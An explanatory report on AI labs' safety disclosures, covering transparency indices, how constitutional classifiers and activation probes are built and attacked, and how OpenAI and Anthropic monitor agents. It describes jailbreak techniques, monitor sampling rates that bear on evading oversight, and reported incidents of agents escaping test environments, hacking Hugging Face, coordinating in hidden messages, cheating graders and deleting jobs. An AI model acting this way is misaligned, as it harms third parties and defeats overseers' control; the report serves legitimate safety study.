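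The count leaves out private testing, as SemiAnalysis cautioned, and some test results for Chinese models are reported without naming the model. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai. It rated three as low risk and nine as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, but has kept most of its reported results anonymous. The developers may well know how their own models did, but outside researchers and other developers who want to compare safeguards do not.

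SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6 per cent cannot show that Chinese labs disclose less. A count of every American release, including minor ones such as GPT-4.1, would probably also show many gaps.

The difference is clearer for the most capable models. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of human control. The period it reviewed included the releases of V4 and K3. Chinese labs may have run such tests on these models, but they had not published a full set. OpenAI's card for Astra, by contrast, covers dangerous capabilities at length.

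### Two scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models, with one point for each of 100 indicators. The indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; the model itself, including its risks and efforts to reduce them; and how people use it after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

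That fall overstates how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers also changed the indicators and added companies. Among the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. Moonshot was not included. IBM scored 95, so a company that sells AI models can score high, though IBM does not compete at the frontier.

DeepSeek scored low even though it publishes technical details such as its learning rates, which earn credit on the index. The index also covers many things that DeepSeek rarely discusses, such as where its data came from and how people use its models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* examined the company's disclosures about its data, including those in the *Nature* supplement. In the supplement, DeepSeek wrote that some web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI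 models, but that it had not deliberately added such material in the final phase of the main training run. The assessors acknowledged that DeepSeek had clarified how it acquired its data, but they still could not tell which parts it had collected from the web and which came from existing public datasets.

The total score has a serious weakness as a guide to safety. A point for describing a safeguard counts the same as a point for disclosing energy use, so two companies with similar totals, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, can be secretive about very different things. The index also scores disclosure, so a company can earn a point by describing a weak safeguard.

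The Future of Life Institute tries to judge the safety practices themselves in its AI Safety Index. Independent experts grade companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and existential safety, which here means having a credible plan to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above the C range. DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D and Alibaba a D-minus, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

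DeepSeek and Alibaba failed on safety frameworks, and none of the three Chinese companies had published one. These failures partly reflect a lack of disclosure, since the experts could not give much credit for a framework that a company had not published. They commended some practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. On some indicators, they thought these rules made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones.

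The Chinese companies also differ from each other. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers and credits it with building some safety research into its products. All the Chinese companies face the same national rules, so those rules alone cannot explain the difference. Z.ai's managers apparently made different choices about what to publish.

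The leading American labs score higher than DeepSeek and Alibaba on both indices, but the gap is modest. Anthropic scored highest of the five on the transparency index, yet earned less than half of the points. Neither index tests whether another developer could rebuild a safeguard from what a company has published, which matters most for the spread of safety methods.

### Alibaba closes its flagship

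The Chinese labs' openness about their models may not last. On 16 November 2026, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max, a flagship model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and kept the weights private. Alibaba had already kept some of its top models closed, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and a preview of Qwen3.6-Max, from April 2026, as models without open weights. Alibaba has promised to release smaller Qwen4 models openly.

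Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without a technical report or model card, according to the technology blog TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). The company said only that it had changed the attention mechanism and some other parts of the architecture. It may still publish a report, but so far it has disclosed less about how it built Qwen4-Max than DeepSeek has about V4.

The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba also said it had upgraded the model's security measures, after a series of incidents raised concern about the cyber risks of open-weight models. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before releasing the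 weights of GLM-5.3.

Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing material about cyberattacks from the training data was a good but imperfect compromise between cost and effectiveness. Other developers would still have to work out how much ordinary programming skill a model loses as a result.

Keeping the weights private lets Alibaba watch for misuse of Qwen4-Max and update its safeguards after launch. But outside researchers can only send the model questions through Alibaba's service. They cannot inspect its internal activations or easily tell whether a refusal comes from the model's training or from a filter around it.

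## Can a classifier safeguard be rebuilt from what is published?

Anthropic has published enough about its constitutional classifiers for a well-staffed lab to build a system of the same kind, but it has not released the data and settings the lab would need to match Anthropic's results or to check whether it had matched them. Most of the published technical detail is in two papers by Anthropic's researchers, from January 2025 and January 2026.

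### From written rules to a classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop universal jailbreaks that could help an untrained person make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. That person would need good answers to many questions in a row, so an imperfect safeguard can still help a great deal. The paper illustrates this with a simplified 50-step project. With an unguarded AI model, the person has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step and about a 1 in 13 chance of completing the whole project. If classifiers cut the average chance per step to 77 per cent, the project succeeds less than once in 400,000 tries. Real projects allow second attempts, so the true benefit is probably much smaller.

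Anthropic starts with a constitution, here two lists of topics, one harmful and one harmless. The harmful list for chemical weapons includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The harmless list includes school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. It also includes harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as phishing scams, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons requests. Adding training examples based on the harmless list improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40 per cent, probably because they learned to separate harmful from harmless requests more exactly.

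Anthropic turns the lists into training data with a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This model writes questions on every topic and both harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals. Anthropic then adds translated and paraphrased versions of the examples, and versions wrapped in known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same request in many forms.

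The team trains two classifiers on this data, both adapted from a Claude model. The input classifier reads the user's message and completes a sentence stating whether the message is harmful. The output classifier reads Claude's answer as it is generated and estimates, after every token, the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Early in training, the team scores each estimate separately. It gradually switches to scoring the highest estimate so far, because in real use one estimate above the threshold is enough to end the answer.

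Anthropic tested a prototype by paying people to attack it. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a single jailbreak that got all ten questions answered at least half as fully as an unguarded model would answer them. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product. An improved version, designed to block questions about chemical weapons, stopped over 95 per cent of automated attacks, compared with 14 per cent for Claude alone. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

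According to Anthropic's later post *next generation constitutional classifiers*, people found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty on the first classifiers. Participants in the programme described in the paper found none, so this jailbreak presumably came from another round of testing.

### Reading the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the first system. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering pieces of it across a harmless-looking message. They could also ask for the answer in disguised language, which the output classifier sometimes couldn't interpret because it never saw the question. These attacks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent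 under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the team because it suggested that someone could find a third that weakened the answers even less.

Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the user's message and then keeps checking the answer in the context of that message. Another lab could copy this change easily, because Anthropic's existing input classifier could do the new job without special training. But the exchange classifier used about 50 per cent more compute than the original pair, since a larger model had to read every answer.

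To save money, the team built a cascade. A cheap classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier, which makes the decision. Frequent false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one uses only a little computing power and doesn't annoy a user. In the first version, about 10 per cent of traffic went to the second stage. The first stage still accounted for about 77 per cent of the cost, because it was a language model that had to read every exchange.

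### The linear probe

The newest system uses a linear probe as the first stage. This adds very little work, because Claude computes its activations anyway. For each token t, the probe calculates:

zₜ = v · aₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here aₜ is the list of Claude's activations at that token from every layer, v is a list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The function σ turns the raw score zₜ into a probability pₜ. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the computation required using Gemma, a family of open-weight Google models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

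A single odd word can push the raw score up, so during training the team averages the score over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. On live conversations, the probe uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

Training the probe raises another difficulty. Each training example has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge every token as it arrives. A harmful exchange may begin with several perfectly innocent sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating them as innocent. The team therefore weights each position by how harmful the probe thinks it looks:

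loss = Σ wₜ × errorₜ, where wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ) / Σ e^(z̄ₛ)

The second sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. The error is −log(pₜ) if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − pₜ) if it is harmless, where pₜ is now calculated from the averaged score. The general formula divides each score by a "temperature", which the team set to 1.

Suppose an exchange has three positions, with averaged scores of −3, 0 and 3. Their weights are about 0.2, 4.7 and 95 per cent. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.09, because the innocent-looking opening gets almost no weight. If it is harmless, the loss is about 2.9, almost all of it from the mistakenly high score at the end. Training therefore pushes the probe to keep its scores low until the exchange contains good evidence of harm.

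When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the classifier's score outweighs the probe's. Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The team found that equal weights were close to the best for this kind of pair, so another lab could start with 0.5 and 0.5 and lose little performance.

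### Ten million exchanges a day

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow" deployment, which scored conversations without affecting what users saw. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal.

For a chatbot with 10 million exchanges a day, these rates would mean:

- 9,450,000 exchanges that only the probe checks
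- 550,000 exchanges that also go to the second classifier
- 5,000 exchanges that the system refuses, or about 1 in 110 of those escalated

At the 0.38 per cent reported for the 2025 system, the chatbot would refuse 38,000 exchanges a day. The 5,000 refusals include any correct ones, so fewer innocent users would be affected.

The team compared the final system with the three earlier ones. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would.

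| System | Computing cost (original = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest system adds a little under 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude, assuming the original pair added about 23.7 per cent, as the 2025 version did. That removes one of the better reasons for a lab to go without a classifier.

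The evidence on robustness is weaker. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No jailbreak got all eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But at the rate testers had earlier found vulnerabilities in the cascade, that many attempts would turn up fewer than two on average, so finding one is hardly evidence of improvement. Even at the original system's rate, testers would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time, assuming that every attempt had the same independent chance of success. However, Anthropic had by then raised the top reward to $35,000 and given testers more guidance, which should have made the later tests harder for the system to pass.

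Paid testers can also miss jailbreaks. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak that fully worked on the two-stage cascade, but the team discloses in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A lab that rebuilt the classifiers and ran a similar programme could easily become overconfident.

### What another lab would still need

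Neither paper comes with a working classifier, so another lab would have to supply several ingredients itself.

| Ingredient | Status | What is public | How another lab could replace the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Partly published, replaceable | Both lists for chemical weapons, but not the rules for the other CBRN weapons | Write its own with weapons experts |
| Data generator | Method published, code withheld, replaceable | The order of the steps, the kinds of rewording and some of the prompts | Write its own code and use a version of its own model without refusal training |
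| Base models | Withheld, replaceable | Which Claude models Anthropic used, and some relative sizes | Use its own models or open-weight ones |
| Thresholds | Withheld, replaceable | The target for most tests, which was to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations | Tune its own classifiers to the same target |
| About 7,000 red-team exchanges | Withheld, replaceable at a cost | How Anthropic instructed, paid and graded the testers | Run its own bounty programme |
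| Production traffic | Withheld, replaceable for a lab with a popular chatbot | The rates of escalation and refusal | Use its own traffic |

Some of the unpublished parts would be useless to other labs. A probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model, so DeepSeek could not use a stolen Claude Sonnet 4.5 probe on its own models. Anthropic also has to train a new probe for each new model. The thresholds would not transfer either, because they depend on the scores that a particular probe and classifier give.

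The rules are harder to replace than they appear in the table. The published list for chemical weapons is short, and a competent chemist could probably extend it. A list for biological weapons requires people who know which steps are difficult for an attacker and which are ordinary laboratory work. If the list is too broad, the classifier will block biology students' questions. Even Anthropic's classifiers for chemical weapons wrongly flagged 26 per cent of questions in a very hard chemistry test, compared with 1.5 per cent in an easier one.

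The 7,000 red-team exchanges are the most valuable data that Anthropic has withheld. The team used them to measure how often attacks got past each classifier, and the best probe let through about 1.4 per cent. Another lab cannot compare its classifier with Anthropic's without the same attacks, but it could collect its own attacks at a modest price. Anthropic's first programme paid out $95,000, not counting the cost of the staff who ran it.

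Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they left out some details to protect the system. But they also put some of Anthropic's tacit knowledge in writing, including a list of easily missed tips to help others reproduce the results. One tip is to throw away machine-written attacks that don't work, because training on them can make the classifier worse. They also found that classifiers learned better when training started from a model that had not yet had any chat or safety training, probably because such a model has no fixed standard for what is harmful.

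Other mistakes come from the software around the classifier. During the first bounty programme, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had worked, but a bug let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. A lab could copy the published method exactly and still make an error like this, so it would need to test the finished product, as well as the classifier, by attacking it.

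### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has published a second design, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), as a case study for other frontier developers who want to use probes. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to classify because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

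The main obstacle was message length. A simple probe averages its score over the whole message, so one harmful sentence has little effect on the score of a long document. This probe missed about 14 per cent of attacks in short messages but 99 per cent in very long ones. The team's preferred design averages over each stretch of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that seem most relevant, and uses the highest average as the message's score. It missed only 3 per cent of attacks in long messages, even though the team had trained it only on short ones. Training a simple probe on long messages also worked, but required 22 times the resources.

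Kramár and colleagues are unusually clear about how they choose a threshold. They pick the one that minimises a weighted average of the error rates:

weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weight

The weight is 50 for each false-alarm rate on ordinary messages, 5 for each rate of missed attacks, and 2 for each false-alarm rate on innocent cybersecurity questions. A one-percentage-point rise in false alarms on ordinary messages therefore counts as much as a ten-point rise in missed attacks. False alarms on ordinary messages count this much because almost all users are harmless. Another lab that disagrees with these weights can choose its own, which is more useful than knowing Google's exact threshold.

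Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind got good results by combining a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of sending everything to Flash, though the margins of error were wide.

The probes are much weaker against attackers who adapt. When another model rewrote each harmful request as an innocent-looking story, the preferred probe missed 42 per cent of them, and Flash alone missed 21 per cent. The team admits that its techniques do little against adaptive attacks. A lab that copied this design would get a filter for careless misuse that takes little compute, but it would need something else to stop a determined attacker. Anthropic's results look stronger, but they concern CBRN weapons and come from a different kind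 of test, so they don't show that its probe is better.

The two teams also give conflicting practical advice. Anthropic's probe works best with activations from every layer, while Google DeepMind's uses a single layer from the middle of the model. Anthropic found it faster to recompute activations during training than to store them, whereas Google DeepMind found it easier to load them once at the start. Both may be right about their own computers and models, but a third lab would have to experiment to learn which advice applied to it.

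Researchers can do some of these experiments on open models. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares five simple detectors that read the final layer of small open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It rates them by F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a detector catches most harmful messages and most of the messages it flags are harmful. On Qwen3-8B, all five scored between 81.9 and 83.4. The model's activations apparently separate harmful from harmless messages fairly well, so the detector's design matters little for ordinary messages. Google DeepMind's results suggest that it matters much more for very long ones.

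### OpenAI's downloadable classifier

In October 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a working classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. A developer gives the model a written policy along with the message to check, and the model reasons about whether the message breaks the policy. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas a constitutional classifier learns its rules in training and has to be retrained on newly generated data when they change.

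A lab could therefore have a basic classifier safeguard running within days, without generating any training data. It would probably be less robust than a constitutional classifier. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with a larger Claude model that was only given instructions, and the trained classifiers blocked more attacks with less compute. This is indirect evidence, since OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard specifically to apply policies. Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of compute, so a lab with many users would want to put a lighter filter in front of it.

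OpenAI's system cards from 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, describe a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation is about biology and, if it is, passes it to a more careful classifier. All three leading American labs have therefore used some kind of two-stage system. The basic ideas are much older. In 2001 researchers used cascades to find faces in photographs, and papers on linear probes date from 2016. In 2025 a team led by Alex McKenzie published a probe with a training method closely related to Anthropic's. A good engineering team in Hangzhou or Beijing might well have arrived at a similar design without reading Anthropic's papers, although the papers would have saved it some failed experiments.

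### An open rebuild

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the clearest attempt to rebuild Anthropic's method from public documents. The technical report comes from Astroware AI, an American company working with an institute in Coimbatore, India. Astroware calls its classifier the first open-weight implementation of the constitutional approach. It built two versions, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, on Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models, so Alibaba's own engineers would have at least as good a starting point.

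Astroware wrote a far more detailed constitution than the one Anthropic published, with 2,940 narrow topics ranging from chemical weapons to fraud, and used it to generate about 1.26 million training examples. For each harmful topic, a language model wrote pairs of messages with similar words but different purposes. For example, a question about committing arson might be paired with one from someone investigating a fire. Nearly half of the examples were borderline but harmless messages. Astroware also based the style of its examples on real messages, because a classifier can otherwise learn to recognise the neat style of machine-written text instead of harmful intent.

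On seven public tests, the smaller version had an average F1 of 90.9, higher than any other open classifier Astroware compared it with, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The larger version scored 92.0. Astroware ran these tests itself. It argues that the tests had mislabelled most of the harmful messages its classifier seemed to miss, but someone outside the company would need to confirm that.

These results show that a small company can turn the published idea into a useful classifier, but not that it can match Anthropic's. The smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of harmless test messages. At that rate, it would block 430,000 of a chatbot's 10 million harmless exchanges a day, whereas Anthropic's system would block about 5,000. The smaller version would probably block far fewer in practice, because the tests contain many more borderline messages than ordinary traffic does.

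The first release of HaloGuard also checks only the user's message and not the model's answer, so it leaves open some of the attacks that led Anthropic to build the exchange classifier. Its scores come from fixed sets of messages, which are easier to handle than people who keep inventing new attacks for money. Astroware has rebuilt roughly the first half of Anthropic's 2025 system and plans to add a classifier for answers later. A frontier lab could probably get further, because it has more staff, more computing power and its own users' conversations. It would also have access to its main model's activations, which it would need for a probe.

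### How long the labs waited to publish

Waiting a year or two to publish a safeguard could slow its spread, even if the lab then published it in full. Anthropic has published its work on constitutional classifiers with little delay. The first paper came out in January 2025, about four months before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind.

The exchange classifier may have taken longer to become public. Cunningham and colleagues give no launch date, but they used it to guard Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025, and their paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, appeared in January 2026, so the delay was at most eight months. The version with the probe was made public within days or weeks of its trial on real traffic, which ended on 1 January 2026. The paper's conference abstract still describes the two-stage cascade as the production system and the probe as something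 the team was exploring. Anthropic apparently moved the probe into its main system while revising the paper.

Google DeepMind's paper, also from January 2026, mentions a recent deployment of probes in Gemini but doesn't date it in the main account. If "recent" means a few months, the delay between deployment and publication was similar to Anthropic's.

HaloGuard appeared in July 2026, about 17 months after Anthropic's first paper. Nobody outside Astroware knows how much of that time the company spent on it, and larger labs may have built their own versions sooner without announcing them. Still, the public waited longer for an open rebuild than for any of the papers.

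Anthropic's published account may already be behind its current practice. Claude Fable 5 has classifiers against misuse in cybersecurity as well as biology, but both papers test only classifiers for CBRN weapons. Another lab could write rules about cyberattacks and follow the same steps, as Astroware did, but it would have the same trouble with innocent questions as Google DeepMind did.

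## How much of internal monitoring becomes public?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described their classifiers in research papers, with formulas and test results. Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed about monitoring their own models at work is in blog posts, risk reports and incident reports, which are less technical. The most detailed account is of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking for the test, so it relied on internal controls to contain the agents and on monitoring to detect any escape.

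### From a log to a stopped run

Monitoring an agent starts with a log of what it did, such as the commands it ran and the websites it tried to reach. An automated monitor, often another AI model, checks the log and sometimes the agent's chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as data theft or an attempt to disable a safeguard. If it finds something serious, it alerts a person. That person or the software must also be able to stop the agent.

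A gap at any of these steps can make the others useless. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a 186-page document, describes a case in which Anthropic had no log of an employee's AI use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started several helper agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to check.

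Some monitors work in real time and can block an action before it takes effect. Offline monitors read logs afterwards, so they don't interrupt anyone's work, but they may find a harmful action only after it has done harm.

A monitor can also judge each action separately or look at the whole session, which researchers call a trajectory. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company moved to whole sessions after giving some staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes kept trying to get around restrictions that would have stopped earlier models, and steps that each looked acceptable could add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the model and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

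OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to log into other employees' machines and failed, which another lab might consider fairly serious. OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays, the share of bad actions caught or the rate of false alarms, though it says it has since tuned the system to interrupt people less. Another lab would learn from this that it should monitor whole sessions, but it would have to design the monitor itself.

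### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI published that post on 20 July, the same day its security staff found evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Many looked for answers online instead of solving the tasks, and some broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

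On 26 August, OpenAI released a technical report on the incident. It is unusually frank about how staff handled three alerts from the company's monitoring systems.

| Date | What set off the alert | What the responders did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents scanned machines on the research network | Traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | A shared software service had stopped working | Found that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and added protections; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
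| 19 July | Unusual requests connected with access rights | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The monitoring software detected the scanning in June, and the responders correctly identified the cause but underestimated how serious it was. People who run hacking tests expect to see hacking, so they can easily explain away an alarm. Another team had already seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, four days before OpenAI made the connection.

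OpenAI says its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the software that graded them. But OpenAI made this estimate knowing what the agents had done, and it does not say how many false alarms the monitoring would have raised.

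### OpenAI's new monitoring system

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored reasoning mostly when staff used coding agents, and less during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the replacement system. Activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole course of events. The system resembles the cascades that protect public chatbots.

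OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success). It monitors all use of Astra with tools, including everyday work by staff. The company aims to alert people within 30 minutes of the system flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

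An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the monitor flags a problem, plus the time the monitor takes to notice it. That would probably be fast enough to interrupt something like the July attack. Greenblatt writes in *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that the agents took up to four hours to develop a way of cheating that worked across the whole test, and spent days on the attempts that followed. But an hour is far too long to prevent damage from a single destructive command. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if the people it pages do not respond quickly.

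OpenAI's internal monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though the company says this varies a lot between tasks. A lab that copied it would need much more extra computing power than the roughly 1 per cent for Anthropic's newest public classifiers, and its customers would never see the system.

The disclosure describes the system's design in enough detail for a competent engineer to diagram it and write down the rule for pausing a run. It omits the prompts for the automated investigators, the thresholds, the number of alerts per day and the number of people needed to answer them. OpenAI promised to share more in a later post.

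### How much of its own traffic Anthropic reads

Anthropic runs two offline monitors on its models' internal work and has disclosed the share of each kind of traffic they read, as listed on ai.rud.is. OpenAI left out figures of this kind.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning from common agent software | The model's output | All |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output | 5% |
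| High-impact actions by common coding agents | The prompt and the output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | The prompt and the output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | The prompt and the output | 0.02%, not consistently |

Readers can use these rates to work out roughly how likely a monitor is to see misbehaviour. If an agent does something suspicious in n exchanges, and the monitor reads each exchange with probability s, the chance that it reads at least one of them is:

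1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

A system that samples 25 per cent of exchanges has a 94 per cent chance of picking at least one of ten suspicious exchanges. At a sampling rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance is 2 per cent, rising to 18 per cent if there are a hundred suspicious exchanges. These figures assume that the system picks exchanges independently, and the monitor must also recognise the problem in the exchanges it reads. According to ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk estimate occurred in traffic that it sampled at 0.2 per cent.

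After a second stage removes likely false alarms, about 50 trajectories a week go to Anthropic's AI control researchers, who study how to keep untrustworthy models from causing harm. If each took half an hour to review, to pick an illustrative figure, the work would take 25 hours a week. This suggests that a lab wouldn't need a large team just to read the final alerts. To judge how reliable the monitors are, a reader would also need to know how many of the 50 are real problems and how many real problems never reach the reviewers.

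Anthropic also acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover all use of agents and has weaknesses that could let someone disable it. It describes these weaknesses only in an unredacted version of the report, partly so that future models don't learn about them from their training data. A researcher from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them. Withholding the details seems reasonable until the rest are fixed, but it also keeps other labs from checking their own systems for the same faults. Anthropic's disclosure goes a little beyond the design level because it includes sampling rates, which are actual settings.

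### What Anthropic changed in August

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after being mistakenly left connected to the internet in an outside testing environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, says the company had monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

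The company has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a similar classifier during reinforcement learning, where monitoring is harder because the model may learn to evade it. Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid encouraging this, but the post does not explain how. That may be the most valuable missing detail for another lab that wants to monitor training. The rest of the post gives more than general principles but less than a full design.

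Anthropic also discloses some human mistakes. Automated monitors check its training environments, the practice tasks that models learn from, for defects such as tasks that a model can solve only by cheating. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. During a month-long freeze in April, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them.

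In the same work, Anthropic found that errors in its software setup had caused a fraction of its training runs to accidentally break the rule against training a model on its own chain of thought. OpenAI has had a similar problem, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the company's analysis of the consequences. A lab that has read about the rule may therefore break it without realizing, so the useful lesson from these disclosures is to check the training software.

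Taken together, the two companies' disclosures in July and August cover different parts of the job.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which models and activities it monitors | Sampling rates for each kind of traffic |
| Alerts | How staff handled three of them | About 50 trajectories a week for people to review |
| False alarms | It tuned an early monitor to interrupt less | A second stage filters them, and people wrongly dismissed some real warnings |
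| Response times | Goals of 30 minutes to alert staff and 30 to decide | Immediate blocking in some tests and training |
| Instructions to reviewers | Pause unless the alarm is clearly false | Stricter criteria for dismissing warnings about training environments |
| Staffing | The kinds of team on call | The kind of researcher who reviews alerts |

### Disclosure after incidents and on schedule

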